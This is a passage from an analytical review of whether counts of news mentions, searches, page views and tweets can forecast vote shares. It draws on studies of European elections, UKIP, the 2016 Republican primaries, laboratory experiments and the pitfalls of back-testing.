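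The formula also shows why a mixture of large and small parties produces high correlations. For the same error in points, the correlation is higher when vote shares vary more. Journalists can write more about the German Christian Democrats than about a party with 6 per cent of the vote without knowing much about public opinion. Among the 35 results below 15 per cent of the vote, Yasseri and Bright found a correlation of only 0.52. The slope for these parties was 0.24, so for an established party outside government, tripling its share of coverage from 5 to 15 per cent raised the forecast from 6.0 to 8.4 per cent of the vote.

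This doesn't prove that newspapers gauge support for small parties less accurately. A narrower range of results by itself lowers a correlation, and choosing parties by how many votes they won also flattens the slope, because it drops the parties that did unexpectedly well. But small parties often need to know whether they are above or below a 5 per cent threshold, and they can't learn this from a news count.

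### Beating the last result

Anyone can forecast an election by assuming that each party will get the same vote share as last time. This takes no effort, can be done years in advance and often works well, because many people vote for the same party each time. Counting articles is worthwhile only if it improves on that forecast.

Yasseri and Bright added this test, which uses each party's result in the most recent national election, to the published version of their study. The table shows how well each set of predictors fitted the 59 vote shares. Adjusted R² is the proportion of the variation that the predictors explain, with a penalty for each extra predictor. The typical errors are calculated from the fit statistics.

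| Predictors | Adjusted R² | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Last national result | 0.66 | 6.1 |
| News share | 0.71 | 5.7 |
| Last national result, news share, whether the party is new or in government | 0.77 | 4.9 |
| All of these and share of Wikipedia page views | 0.78 | 4.6 |

News share predicted vote share slightly better than the last national result did, and the two together did better than either alone. The margins are small, and Yasseri and Bright measured all the errors on the same results they used to estimate the lines. Errors in a new election would be larger, especially for the models with more predictors. The last national result is also a weak benchmark, because many people vote differently in European elections than in national ones.

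In Yasseri and Bright's model of each party's gain or loss since the previous European election, the slope for news share was −0.02. News share, whether the party was new and whether it was in government together explained 5 per cent of the variation, with an adjusted R² of −0.02. A negative adjusted R² means that the predictors did worse than irrelevant ones would be expected to. A model using the party's change at the last national election had an adjusted R² of 0.15, which fell to 0.13 when news and party status were added.

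It seems odd that news share improves on the last result but can't explain change. The reason is that a mention share shows how large a party is, not where it started. Suppose that two established opposition parties each get 20 per cent of the mentions, and that one won 30 per cent at the last national election and the other 10. Since their mention shares are equal, news share alone cannot explain why one is falling and the other rising. Yasseri and Bright's combined model for such parties is

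vote share = 3.32 + 0.29 × last national result + 0.45 × news share

Yasseri and Bright's model that includes news coverage gives the larger party 21.0 per cent and the smaller one 15.2. Their simpler model, which uses only the last national result, gives 24.1 and 11.9. Adding coverage lowers the larger party's forecast and raises the smaller party's, each by about 3 points. So the sign of change is the difference between a party's coverage and its previous vote. A forecaster could also compare the party's mention share with its mention share before the last election, which Yasseri and Bright did not try.

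Wikipedia page views, by contrast, were almost unrelated to the size of a party's vote but considerably improved the model of change in its vote. A model that combined page views with the change at the last national election and an adjustment for new parties had an adjusted R² of 0.37, so page views explained only a minority of the change. In the model without national results, an established party with half of the page views gained about 20 points on average, and the adjustment cut that effect by more than half for new parties.

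A forecast that simply repeats the last election's result is harder to beat in some elections than in others. In Germany in 2013, it easily beat the tweet counts that Jungherr and colleagues tested. In Italy in 2018, Fronzetti Colladon's forecast from online news had a mean absolute error of 4.0 points, while the 2013 results of the same six parties or their predecessors, rescaled in the same way, would have been off by about 7. The larger error comes mainly from the Lega, which rose from 5 per cent of the six-party vote to 19. Online news clearly beat the last result that year, but almost any current information would have.

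### Television, page views and searches

The American evidence concerns television. In *Wikipedia: A Challenger's Best Friend?*, Hamza Salem and Fabian Stephany counted how often CNN, MSNBC, Fox News and local CBS stations mentioned each candidate's full name in the 2016 and 2018 congressional campaigns. Among their 165 Senate candidates, as noted earlier, television coverage explained about 30 per cent of the variation in vote share and Wikipedia page views explained about half. The slope for television fell from 0.24 to 0.08 when the model included both, so page views already captured most of the relationship between television coverage and vote share.

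The calibration line for television was

vote share = 31.0 + 0.237 × share of television mentions

According to this line, a Senate candidate with no television mentions would still win 31 per cent of the vote, because most candidates in the data have a major party's loyal voters behind them. In a race between two candidates with 70 and 30 per cent of the mentions, the line predicts vote shares of 47.6 and 38.1 per cent. These add up to only 86, probably because some races in the data had three or more candidates. Rescaling them to 100 gives 55.5 and 44.5, so a 40-point lead in mentions corresponds to a predicted 11-point lead in votes.

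Salem and Stephany did not test the candidates' mentions against the previous result, but their data on the House of Representatives allow a similar comparison. Whether a candidate already held the seat explained 51 per cent of the variation in vote share, compared with 46 per cent for page views. Sitting members averaged 63.5 per cent of the vote and other candidates 38. Adding the share of page views to a model that predicted winners from incumbency, campaign funds and other factors did not improve its accuracy of 94 per cent. Attention may still help predict the few close races, but overall accuracy is a poor measure of that.

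Erokhin (2025), in *Applying Google Trends to Analyze Electoral Outcomes*, made the widest comparison, with 158 candidates or parties in 42 national elections held in 2024. For each day of the last week before the vote, he calculated each contender's share of the Google searches for all the contenders, and then averaged the seven shares. The line was

vote share = 3.28 + 0.767 × search share

and it explained 51.5 per cent of the variation. A contender with half of the searches had a forecast of 41.6 per cent of the vote and, in a separate model, a 58 per cent chance of finishing first. The slope did not differ significantly between regions of the world.

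The model is less accurate for forecasting than its explained variation suggests. Its fit statistics imply a typical error of about 15 percentage points, almost three times as large as for newspapers in the European elections. Search shares could still explain half of the variation because the results varied so widely. The sample includes elections in Russia, Azerbaijan and Rwanda, where the president officially won 99 per cent. Such official landslides widen the range of vote shares, and it is doubtful whether they measure support at all.

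Erokhin also chose the contenders after the votes, taking up to five with the largest vote shares, whereas a forecaster would have had to guess which ones those would be. Erokhin describes the study as descriptive, not predictive, and recommends that later work test the line on new elections and compare it with polls.

The next table compares the calibration lines. The last two columns give the forecast vote share, before any rescaling, for an option with 10 or 50 per cent of the attention.

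| Study | Attention measured | Line | At 10% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yasseri and Bright, established parties outside government | Newspapers | 3.7 + 0.66x | 10.3 | 36.7 |
| Yasseri and Bright, governing parties | Newspapers | −2.6 + 1.01x | 7.5 | 47.9 |
| Salem and Stephany, Senate | Television | 31.0 + 0.24x | 33.4 | 42.9 |
| Salem and Stephany, Senate | Wikipedia page views | 24.8 + 0.37x | 28.5 | 43.2 |
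| Erokhin | Google searches | 3.3 + 0.77x | 10.9 | 41.6 |

At 50 per cent of the attention, every line gives less than 50 per cent of the vote, so the most prominent option tends to get more attention than votes. At 10 per cent, the lines differ by up to 26 points. Much of this difference comes from who is on the ballot. A candidate with little coverage is often a major-party nominee in a Senate race but usually the leader of a small party in a European election. A forecaster therefore can't use a line from another kind of election.

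Different kinds of attention do not always move together. *Road to the White House* (2020) tracked news coverage, tweets and Google searches for the candidates in the 2020 Democratic primaries. The three broadly rose and fell together, with fairly high correlations for Amy Klobuchar and Bernie Sanders. For Joe Biden and Kamala Harris, news and tweets were closely correlated, but searches were almost unrelated to tweets and only very weakly related to news. So if search shares forecast one election well, that would not show that news shares would have done so too, even for the same candidate.

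### Tone instead of volume

Barclay, Venkat and Pichandy (2015), in *Media Effect*, analysed articles about the main national parties in four leading English-language newspapers during India's 2014 general election. The newspapers' overall bias towards a party correlated strongly and positively with its result, and the team's model predicted vote shares with a reported accuracy of 90.2 per cent. In *Twitter Sentiments*, the same team hand-coded the sentiment of tweets about the election and reported an accuracy of 83.9 per cent for tweets from the month before voting.

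As in the Dutch case, newspapers ranked ahead of Twitter. But this is one election, and the articles date from 7 April to 12 May, the period in which Indians voted, so forecasters would have had no lead time. English-language newspapers also reach a small minority of Indian voters, so their coverage more likely reflected the electorate's mood than produced the result. The accuracy figures are hard to interpret without a benchmark, since repeating the last election's result as the forecast might also have scored well.

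For a forecaster who counts mentions, the study is at most a hint that tone could help. But Sanders and van den Bosch report that in their earlier work, filtering tweets by relevance and sentiment did not make the counts more precise, and neither did correcting for the age and sex of Twitter users.

### From print and television to online news

Sanders and van den Bosch wanted to include news websites but found them hard to search, often because of paywalls. They conjecture that the sites' coverage would correlate strongly with that of the newspapers. This is plausible for newspapers' own websites, which publish much of the same material. Large parties are also likely to get more coverage than small ones in any medium. Findings about television are less safe to apply to websites, since a national news channel has limited airtime and can ignore most Senate races, while a website can publish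 an article about each of them.

Newer evidence on online news suggests that biases in coverage may not carry over from one country to another. *Cross-National Evidence of Disproportionate Media Visibility for the Radical Right* (2026) used Media Cloud to collect 21,528 online news items about the 2024 European elections in Austria, Germany, Ireland, Poland and Portugal. The items came from at least eight popular news sites in each country, including those of newspapers, television channels and radio stations. Radical-right parties got disproportionately high visibility, whereas Dutch newspapers had given the PVV, also a radical-right party, too little coverage. A forecaster who raised the radical right's predicted share based on the Dutch papers would have increased the error in those five countries.

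The reversal could come from the medium, the countries or the passage of time. It could also come from the counting, because the 2026 study included only articles about the election, while the Dutch counts included any article that named a party. Disproportionate coverage also doesn't always mislead a forecaster. A party that has doubled its support since the last election should get more coverage than its old vote share would suggest, and this would mislead a forecaster only if the party's share of coverage exceeded the share of the vote it was about to receive.

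*Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026) compared the attention that search engines and chatbots gave each political leaning with online news coverage, polls and previous results. This is similar to the comparison recommended earlier for forecasters. For the American presidential election, however, the study collected articles from leading newspapers up to election day, and a forecast made in advance could not include all of them.

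The study also describes how Media Cloud, unlike print archives, searches the full HTML of a page, the code from which a browser displays it. A page may therefore match because it links to another story about a party, even if the article itself never names that party. Such links tend to go to the most popular stories of the day, which would inflate the share of whoever is already prominent and make the correct slope for online counts lower than the slope for print. Forecasters can check for this by seeing whether the search terms appear in the article text of a sample of matching pages.

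## Whether coverage moves support: time series, surveys and experiments

Parties that get more coverage tend to get more votes, but election results alone can't show whether journalists respond to voters, voters respond to journalists, or events influence both. To tell these apart, researchers compare coverage with polls over months or years, match what individual voters read with how they later voted, or show volunteers fictional news stories. The answer affects whether a sudden jump in mentions is a reason to raise a candidate's forecast.

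### What it means for coverage to come first

Most of the studies over time use vector autoregression, a statistical model that predicts each series from the past values of all of them. For one party's coverage and support, with a delay of one month, the model has two equations:

support now = a + b × support last month + c × coverage last month

coverage now = d + e × coverage last month + f × support last month

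The researcher estimates the six numbers from the data. If c is above zero, last month's coverage helps predict this month's support, even after accounting for last month's support. If f is above zero, support helps predict coverage in the same way. Models used in practice include several past months and terms for elections and other outside events.

When past coverage improves the prediction of support, researchers say that coverage "Granger-causes" support, after the economist Clive Granger. But coverage can pass this test without affecting support. Suppose newspapers preview a party's conference in September and the conference wins the party new supporters in October. Coverage rises before support, even though the previews changed nobody's mind. The test can also miss a real effect. If journalists react to a poll within a day, monthly figures put the poll and the reaction in the same month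 and don't show which came first.

Forecasters can accept the problem of the conference, because they want to predict votes and the previews would still have been a useful sign. The test even shows whether counting articles adds anything to the polls, which is what forecasters need to know. But an effect can pass the test and still be too small to matter, so its size is as important as its direction.

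### The UK Independence Party

The UK Independence Party (UKIP), which campaigned for Britain to leave the European Union, rose from the fringe to 16 per cent in one pollster's monthly figures. Critics accused the press and the BBC of promoting it, while the BBC and the broadcasting regulator Ofcom replied that its popularity justified the coverage. Murphy and Devine (2018), in *Does Media Coverage Drive Public Support for UKIP*, tested these claims against each other. They counted 65,416 articles naming the party in British national newspapers between January 2004 and April 2017. Most of the newspapers were print titles, but the group included MailOnline and Express Online. They measured support with one Ipsos MORI poll a month.

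Murphy and Devine's model uses monthly changes, and each coefficient is roughly the percentage change in support that goes with a 1 per cent change in articles. The coefficient was 0.10 for coverage one month earlier, 0.083 for two months and 0.085 for three. If coverage had been irrelevant, a pattern this strong would have turned up by chance about 3 per cent of the time. They found no evidence that support predicted later coverage, since a pattern as strong as the one they got would have turned up by chance 71 per cent of the time. They point out that earlier research on anti-immigrant parties in Belgium, the Netherlands and Germany had also found that coverage preceded support.

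The estimated effect of coverage was small. With a coefficient of 0.10, a party with 10 per cent support whose coverage doubles would have about 10.7 per cent a month later. Given the uncertainty around the coefficient, the gain could be anywhere from zero to about 1.5 points. If the party had 100 of 1,000 mentions and its count rises to 200 while its rivals' counts stay the same, its mention share rises from 10 to 18.2 per cent. A forecast that used mention share directly would therefore raise the party by about 8 points, although the estimated effect of the coverage is less than 1 point.

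In Murphy and Devine's illustration, a 35 per cent increase in articles goes with about 1 point more support, starting from UKIP's peak of 16 per cent. The 35 per cent is 1,847 extra articles divided by the 5,212 published in the busiest month. In an average month, with about 400 articles, 1,847 more would be an increase of about 450 per cent. A gain of 1 point is therefore what an exceptional surge might bring, and surges that large happened in about one month in a hundred.

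The finding that support did not affect coverage may also be unreliable. Article counts are exact, but a single poll contains sampling noise, which makes it harder to detect journalists reacting to real changes in support. The model shows signs of this noise. After a month in which UKIP's support rose by 10 per cent of its previous level, it predicts a fall of about 5 per cent the next month, as one would expect if many of the rises were due to chance. The model explains only 16 per cent of the monthly variation in support.

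Murphy and Devine partly answered this objection by repeating the analysis with weekly data from May 2010 to April 2017, using the average of all available polls. Coverage again predicted support, with coefficients between 0.03 and 0.05 for each of the next six weeks, and rising support did not predict more coverage. The joint test is harder to assess because its table in the article's *Supplementary Information* repeats the monthly figures, including the degrees of freedom, apparently by mistake. The supplement also reports a weaker link when they counted articles naming UKIP's leader instead of the party. Fronzetti Colladon found the reverse in Italy, where leaders' names gave better forecasts, although that study predicted how several parties would divide the vote rather than changes in one party's polls.

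Fronzetti Colladon's rule is that the best articles for forecasting come from the week ending seven days before the vote. One of his explanations was that articles need time to reach voters. In the weekly UKIP figures, however, no week stood out, since articles from one week earlier predicted changes in support about as well as those from five weeks earlier.

Polls and articles were also closely linked within the same month, but the model can't show which came first. Murphy and Devine acknowledge that coverage and support may each drive the other in less than a month, or that something else drives both. European elections could plausibly do so. In the month of such an election, there were about four times as many articles about UKIP as the model would otherwise predict, and support was about 1.5 times as high, although the estimate for support is imprecise.

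### The case that UKIP's standing drew the coverage

Deacon and Wring (2015), who had tracked British election reporting for years, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In *The UK Independence Party, populism and the British news media*, they attribute the growth in UKIP's coverage mainly to its electoral gains, along with changes in how UKIP and its opponents handled publicity. They found little evidence that the media's appetite for a good story had helped the party.

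Deacon and Wring had set out some of the figures earlier that year in *Pints and pratfalls*, on Loughborough University's blog. In the 2001 general election, UKIP's representatives made up 0.05 per cent of the party politicians quoted or cited in a sample of leading news. Their share was 0.4 per cent in 2005 and 0.6 per cent in 2010, when UKIP won 3.1 per cent of the vote. In the last four weeks before the 2014 European election, the party got 4.25 times as much national press coverage as in the same period before the 2010 election. They argue that news organisations could not ignore UKIP by then because of its electoral momentum. Ofcom had also classed UKIP as a major party in England and Wales, which obliged commercial broadcasters to give it the same prominence as the other main parties in constituency reports.

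The two accounts conflict less than they seem to because they cover different lengths of time. Deacon and Wring explain why UKIP had far more coverage in 2014 than in 2010. Murphy and Devine analyse month-to-month changes with delays of up to three months, so their method removes most of the slow rise that Deacon and Wring explain. A regulator's decision to reclassify a party after several years of good results is a clear case of support leading to coverage, but a model limited to three-month delays would not detect it.

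Individual months don't settle the matter either. Murphy and Devine looked for periods when coverage rose although support had been flat or falling. Between July and August 2013, the number of articles per month rose from 613 to 1,154. UKIP's support kept falling until November, from 11 to 8 per cent, and then recovered to its earlier peak. They suggest that the steady coverage may have stopped the fall and made the recovery possible. A forecaster who raised UKIP's figure in August because of the extra articles would have been wrong for three months.

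Over several years, UKIP's coverage therefore seems to have tracked its support reasonably well, though with a delay, while monthly jumps in coverage added a little information about where support was heading. This fits the finding from European elections that a party's share of the news matches the size of its vote much better than it matches its gains and losses.

### Donald Trump and the 2016 Republican contest

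The best-known claim that journalists made a candidate popular is about Trump's rise in 2015. In the American presidential primaries, voters choose each party's nominee, and political scientists call the year before them the invisible primary. *Pre-Primary News Coverage of the 2016 Presidential Race* (Patterson, 2016) examined that year using reports from CBS, Fox, NBC and five newspapers, hand-coded by staff at the company Media Tenor.

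Journalists usually give the most space to candidates who lead the polls or raise a lot of money. Trump was doing neither when his coverage took off, and he entered the race much more prominent in the news than in the polls. From his announcement on 16 June to the end of the year, he got a third of the coverage given to the leading Republicans, almost twice as much as Jeb Bush, who came next. By the end of the year his poll ratings were high enough to justify a front-runner's coverage. Patterson concludes that the coverage had raised them, and calls Trump arguably the first nominee created by the media.

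The order of events is consistent with that conclusion but does not prove it. Trump was also holding rallies and taking positions on immigration that his rivals avoided, and some voters would have liked him even with less coverage. Reuning and Dietrich (2019), in *Media Coverage, Public Interest, and Support in the 2016 Republican Invisible Primary*, tested the order more formally with daily data from 1 June 2015 to 31 January 2016, the day before the Iowa caucuses. They measured each candidate's share of mentions in the closed captions of CNN, Fox News and MSNBC, share of Google searches, and average support in about 200 national polls. They fitted a separate vector autoregression for each of eight candidates and included the seven televised debates as outside events.

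They then estimated what happens over the following five days when a candidate's share of mentions rises by 1 percentage point. The share of searches rose for all eight candidates, and Trump's increase was statistically detectable for three days. Support in the polls rose only for Trump, and that gain faded faster than his gain in searches. Reuning and Dietrich give the sizes of these effects only in graphs, but they describe the gain in support as modest. More searches or better polls did not lead to significantly more television coverage for any candidate.

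Coverage may still help predict support for the other seven candidates. Reuning and Dietrich estimated daily support by averaging polls over three weeks, which spreads out a sudden gain so that only part of it appears within five days. Coverage of the other candidates also varied little. In an interview for *Do the media drive presidential primaries?* (Grossmann, 2023), the political scientist Zachary Scott estimated that Trump rarely had less than 40 per cent of the coverage, in a field where equal treatment would have given each of 17 candidates about 6 per cent. If a voter sees four stories about Trump and one about Ted Cruz, one more story about Cruz than the week before may not be enough to help him.

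The finding that polls did not affect coverage is also hard to accept in full. Patterson describes how Carly Fiorina's coverage doubled after a strong debate performance raised her poll numbers, then turned critical as they fell. Reuning and Dietrich's model treats debates separately, so it may attribute some of that coverage to the debate rather than the polls. In the same interview programme, Reuning said daily data may be too coarse, because a story can spread on social media and reach television within minutes.

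The size of Trump's lead in coverage is a bigger problem than its timing for forecasting votes from mention shares. His share depended heavily on which media the researchers counted. Patterson found that Trump received a third of the coverage, while Reuning found that he had more than half of cable news mentions throughout the period. Trump led the polls but never had majority support. The cable figures would have predicted the right winner but overestimated his support by a wide margin.

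### Surges that fade

News coverage of a candidate often falls as quickly as it rose. The political scientists John Sides and Lynn Vavreck described this pattern as discovery, scrutiny and decline. Journalists discover a challenger and write far more about that person, the attention brings out damaging stories, and then support and coverage fall and the cycle repeats with another challenger. Their main example was the 2012 Republican nomination contest, in which Rick Perry, Herman Cain and others went through this cycle while Mitt Romney's coverage stayed fairly steady.

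A forecaster who counted articles during one of these surges would have put the wrong person close to first place. Scott said on Grossmann's programme that he had tested whether the pattern holds in other years by plotting each candidate's share of coverage in the contested primaries from 2000 to 2020. He left out the Democratic race of 2000 because it had only two candidates. Challengers took turns at or near the top in about half of the remaining eight races: the Democratic races of 2004 and 2020 and the Republican races of 2008 and 2012. The pattern did not fit the Republican race of 2000, the Democratic race of 2008 or either race in 2016.

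The test is informal, since Scott judged the graphs by eye, and it measures only coverage, so it can't show whether support fell along with the articles. It still gives forecasters a reason to distrust any fixed rule about surges, because discounting every surge would have worked well for Perry and badly for Trump. Counting articles over a longer window partly helps, because a candidate who has led the coverage for months is less likely to be a passing discovery. But long-lasting attention can also come from a scandal, as it did for François Fillon.

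### Volume against tone

Mention share ignores whether an article praises or attacks a candidate. The 2015 Democratic contest shows why a forecast may need both the amount and the tone of coverage. According to Patterson, Hillary Clinton got about three times as much coverage as Bernie Sanders, but hers was more negative than positive in 11 of the 12 months, while his was the most favourable of any leading candidate in either party. Clinton still led Sanders in the national polls at the end of the year, but her lead had shrunk from nearly 60 points to about 25.

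Volume correctly put Clinton ahead of Sanders, and she went on to win the nomination. Tone would have wrongly put Sanders ahead, though it matched the direction in which the race was moving. If the two had been the only candidates, a three-to-one ratio would have meant mention shares of 75 and 25 per cent, a 50-point lead that was about twice Clinton's actual lead in the polls at the end of the year.

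Tone partly follows the polls, which complicates using volume for the size of a candidate's support and tone for its direction. Patterson argues that reporters build stories around whether a candidate is leading, trailing, gaining or losing ground. They write warmly about someone who is gaining and look for faults in someone who is falling. Jeb Bush's coverage was favourable while he led in early 2015 and 70 per cent negative by December, after his support had collapsed. Adding tone to a forecast that already uses polls may count the same information twice.

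Bad coverage does not harm every party equally. In the 2014 European election campaign, about nine in ten national press items that focused on UKIP dealt with its gaffes, alleged racism, electoral difficulties or other faults, based on Deacon and Wring's categories. UKIP came first in that election. Murphy and Devine found that coverage of UKIP preceded support for it, even though they thought most of the coverage was hostile. They suggest that voters who distrust the press may take its criticism of an anti-establishment party as a recommendation. In a small example from their data, coverage and support both rose in April 2006, when David Cameron, then leader of the Conservative Party, called UKIP "fruitcakes, loonies and closet racists". The gain in support lasted about three months. Fillon, a former prime minister running as an honest conservative, lacked the anti-establishment appeal that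 may have protected UKIP.

Surveys during a campaign can separate the effects of coverage volume and tone more carefully. For Denmark's 2007 election, Hopmann and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of election news coverage*, combined a daily record of how the main television news bulletins covered each party with daily surveys that reached 5,083 people. They estimated the effects of each party's visibility and tone in one model. Murphy and Devine cite the study as showing that coverage was among the best predictors of a party's success in that election. The result concerns television in a short campaign with many parties, where voters can switch between similar parties without changing their views much.

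News counts also miss what parties do outside the media. Johann, Kleinen-von Königslöw and colleagues combined a content analysis of news with survey data to explain why people change their voting preference during a campaign. They compared the visibility and tone of news reports with direct contact between parties and voters, and in-person canvassing stood out as a reason to switch to the party that did it. If one party has many more volunteers than its rivals, its share of mentions will probably underestimate its support, but a poll taken after the canvassing will not.

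### What individual voters read

None of the time-series studies can show that the people who changed their minds had seen the coverage. Stier, Froio and Ho (2023), in *Mainstreaming the populist radical right?*, addressed this by recording what people read. About 6,000 volunteers in France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Britain installed software that logged the websites they visited on their desktop computers around the European election of May 2019. They answered one survey about four weeks before the vote and another in the two weeks after it. A language model identified the topics of the news articles they had opened.

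This is the most direct evidence about online news, but Stier and colleagues measured exposure to political issues, not to party names. They tested whether people who read more about immigration or the European Union (EU), two issues the radical right campaigns on, were more likely to vote for it. Their model adjusted for each person's age, education, political views and voting intention in the first survey.

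People who had read more news about the EU were more likely to vote for a radical-right party. The predicted probability was 4 per cent for someone who had read no such articles in the month before the election and 20 per cent for someone who had read 54 (plausible range 11 to 34). Among people who had been undecided in the first survey, it rose from 6 to 62 per cent (range 29 to 87). These are extreme comparisons, because only 13 people had read more than 54 articles. On the same curve, the probability would be roughly 8 per cent for someone who had read four articles.

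Immigration news had no such effect overall. Among people who already intended to vote for the radical right, reading six articles on immigration was associated with a fall in the probability of doing so, from 41 to 16 per cent. Stier and colleagues suspect they got this strange result because the software classed some articles about travel and foreign food as immigration news. The negative effect disappeared when they kept only articles that also mentioned the EU.

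They say the design can't establish cause and effect. Someone warming to an anti-EU party may start reading about the EU for that reason, and two surveys a month apart would not always show which change came first. This matters less to a forecaster than two other features of the data.

In the month before a European election, two-thirds of the participants did not open a single online article about the EU, according to software that tracked their desktop browsing but not their use of phones, television or newspapers. Mention share also counts articles nobody opened, so it can't be a good measure of what voters saw, at least for people who read the news on a desktop computer. If mention shares still match vote shares, the likelier reason is that journalists write about parties that already have support.

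An article can also help a party without naming it. A report on an EU budget dispute adds nothing to any party's mention share, yet reading such reports was associated with voting for the radical right, and also for liberal parties, several of which strongly favoured the EU. A forecaster who counts only party names would miss this, and one who counted articles on the issue would still have to work out which side they helped.

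### Experiments with invented candidates

In an experiment, the researcher decides who sees which name, so a candidate's popularity can't cause the exposure. Cindy Kam and Elizabeth Zechmeister ran three laboratory experiments in which they flashed a fictitious candidate's name on a screen too briefly for people to notice it. People exposed to the name supported the candidate more than people who were not (Kam 2013). This seemed to be mainly because a familiar name made the candidate look more likely to win. The effect disappeared when participants learned which candidate already held the office.

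They also tested this during a county council election, putting up yard signs for an invented candidate, Ben Griffin, on a busy street near a school. The school's parents' association then sent parents a survey that listed Griffin with five real candidates and one other invented name. According to WHYY's *Campaign signs influence how we vote more than you might realize*, nearly a quarter of those who replied put Griffin in their top three. That is weak evidence that the signs worked, because someone picking three of the seven names at random would pick Griffin 43 per cent of the time. Kam's better evidence is that people who had been exposed to the signs supported Griffin more than people who had not.

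In *Headlines win elections*, Pfister, Schwarz and colleagues (2023) asked volunteers to look through 40 front pages of an invented online newspaper and follow the prices of five shares, with a 50-cent bonus for picking the best one. Each page also had a headline, unrelated to the task, about a politician called Smith or Jones. In the first three experiments, one name appeared in 38 of the headlines and the other in two. In the fourth, only one name appeared. Straight afterwards, the volunteers voted for Smith or Jones as the country's leader.

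| Tone of the headlines | Frequent name's share of headlines (%) | Frequent name's share of votes (%) | Voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral to mildly positive | 95 | 81.8 | 88 |
| Clearly negative | 95 | 41.6 | 89 |
| Balanced mix | 95 | 63.2 | 144 |
| Balanced mix | 100 | 69.2 | 143 |

When the headlines were negative, the result did not differ significantly from an even split, so bad news cancelled the advantage of being known without clearly reversing it. In the two experiments with balanced headlines, volunteers also rated the name they saw more often as more active and assertive, although the headlines gave them little reason to.

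These experiments are the strongest evidence that mentions can cause votes, but they also show that a mention share needs calibration before it is used as a vote share. When headlines were balanced, a name with 95 per cent of the mentions won 63 per cent of the votes. Raising a name's share of mentions from 50 to 95 per cent added 13 points to its vote share, or about 0.3 points for each point of mentions. The slope for television mentions in American Senate races is similar, at 0.24, but the match may be a coincidence because the Senate figure comes from real candidates whose coverage partly reflected their popularity.

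The conditions also favoured a large effect, because the volunteers knew nothing else about Smith or Jones, had no party loyalty to guide them, and voted minutes after seeing the last headline. Pfister and colleagues expect the result to apply mainly to local races and primaries, and not to voters who have already settled on a party. Green and colleagues (2016), who tested real lawn signs in four field experiments, likewise note that the effect of seeing a name seems to fade when voters have other relevant information.

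The UKIP estimates are consistent with this limit. UKIP, which most voters had heard of, gained less than a point from a doubling of its coverage, whereas an unknown name in the laboratory gained 13 points or more from dominating the news. The evidence on tone conflicts. Negative headlines wiped out the advantage of an invented politician, but UKIP gained support during years of largely hostile coverage. The experiment could not reproduce the loyalty of voters who see the press as an opponent, which may explain the difference.

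In a general election between well-known parties, a forecaster has little reason to add points to a party just because its coverage rose last week. The case is better in a crowded primary or a council race, where many voters barely know the candidates. But those races also get the least news. A council race may produce only a few dozen articles, so one agency story repeated across outlets could change the shares of coverage by more than the effect the forecaster hopes to detect.

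## Forecasts published before the vote and forecasts fitted afterwards

Most of the tests described so far were back-tests, which usually make a method look more accurate than it will be at the next election, even if the researcher is careful and honest.

### The best of 48 versions

Suppose a forecaster back-tests article counts on one election and is unsure which settings to use. The options are four time windows, three lists of names (parties, leaders or both), two sets of news sites, and two text lengths (the whole article or only its opening). These give 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 48 versions of the forecast, and the forecaster could defend any of them. Suppose also that the method is mediocre, so each version has only a 5 per cent chance of coming within an average of 2 points of the result. If the versions' errors were independent, the chance that all 48 would fail is 0.95⁴⁸, or about 9 per cent.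 The forecaster would therefore have about a 91 per cent chance of finding at least one version that looks excellent.

The errors aren't independent, because the versions share many articles. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If the versions miss by 6 points on average, and luck in a particular election gives each version's error a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of 48 independent versions would typically miss by only about 2.7 points. If all the versions shared half of the variance due to luck, the best would miss by about 3.6. At the next election the luck would be different, and the chosen version would again miss by about 6 points on average.

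Some versions may be better than others, but one election isn't enough to tell good settings from lucky ones. A forecaster can test a version by choosing it based on one election and applying it unchanged to a second. Fronzetti Colladon's one-week lead passed this test in Italy, though only weakly.

The method can also look better than it is if 48 researchers each try one version and only those with good results publish. Gayo-Avello (2012) complained in *I Wanted to Predict Elections with Twitter* that negative results were rare in the literature on forecasting from tweets, where the best-known dispute about back-tests took place.

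### The quarrel over the 2009 German election

Some of the earliest evidence for counting names came from the linguist Jean Véronis, who counted how often major daily newspapers mentioned each candidate in the 2007 French presidential election. According to the blog Earning My Turns (2007), the counts matched the first-round result significantly better than the polls did. This was also a back-test, since Véronis reported the match after the first round.

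Tumasjan, Sprenger and colleagues (2010), in *Predicting Elections with Twitter*, cited Véronis and tried the same idea on tweets. They collected 104,003 tweets from 13 August to 19 September 2009, ending eight days before the German federal election. About 70,000 named one of the six parties in parliament, and the rest named their leading politicians. Each party's share of the party mentions differed from its share of the votes cast for the six by an average of 1.65 percentage points, and the parties ranked in the same order by mentions as by votes. Tumasjan and colleagues concluded that the number of tweets came close to the accuracy of election polls, which surprised them because 4 per cent of the users had written more than 40 per cent of the messages.

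Jungherr, Jürgens and Schoen (2011), in *Why the Pirate Party Won the German Election of 2009*, repeated the count with tweets they had collected themselves. For the same parties and dates, they got a mean absolute error of 1.51 points, so the original finding was not an arithmetic mistake. When they added the Pirate Party, the error rose to 9.4 points. The Pirates got 34.8 per cent of the mentions, compared with 18.6 per cent for Angela Merkel's CDU, but won 2.1 per cent of the votes cast for the seven parties.

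They also changed the dates, keeping the original six parties:

| Tweets counted (2009) | Mean absolute error (points) |
|---|---|
| 13 August to 27 September (election day) | 2.13 |
| 13 August to 19 September (original dates) | 1.51 |
| 20 August to 19 September | 1.62 |
| 27 August to 19 September | 1.82 |
| 3 to 19 September | 1.90 |
| 10 to 19 September | 2.17 |
| 17 to 19 September | 3.34 |

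The original dates gave the smallest error of the seven periods. This doesn't show that Tumasjan and colleagues tried other dates and picked the best. Among the periods ending on 19 September, longer ones did better, as expected if they smooth out daily jumps in attention. But the paper gave no reason for stopping on 19 September, and someone who thought the last days before a vote were most informative would have counted from 17 September and more than doubled the error.

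The choice of parties mattered much more than the choice of dates. Jungherr and colleagues argued that if the Pirates were left out because everyone knew they would not enter parliament, that knowledge probably came partly from polls, in which case the method depended on the polls it was supposed to complement. A forecaster could avoid polls by counting only the parties that already hold seats, which would have given the original six in 2009. But that rule would have left out Podemos in Spain in 2014, so it fails in the elections where a forecast would be most useful.

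Tumasjan and colleagues replied in *Where There is a Sea There are Pirates* (2012) that the evidence supported their conclusions well. Gayo-Avello was not persuaded, and thought they had toned down their claims by saying that tweets should complement polls rather than replace them and that prediction had not been their main finding. The first criticism is a little unfair, because the 2010 paper had already suggested that Twitter might complement polls. The second is harder to answer, because that paper was titled *Predicting Elections with Twitter*.

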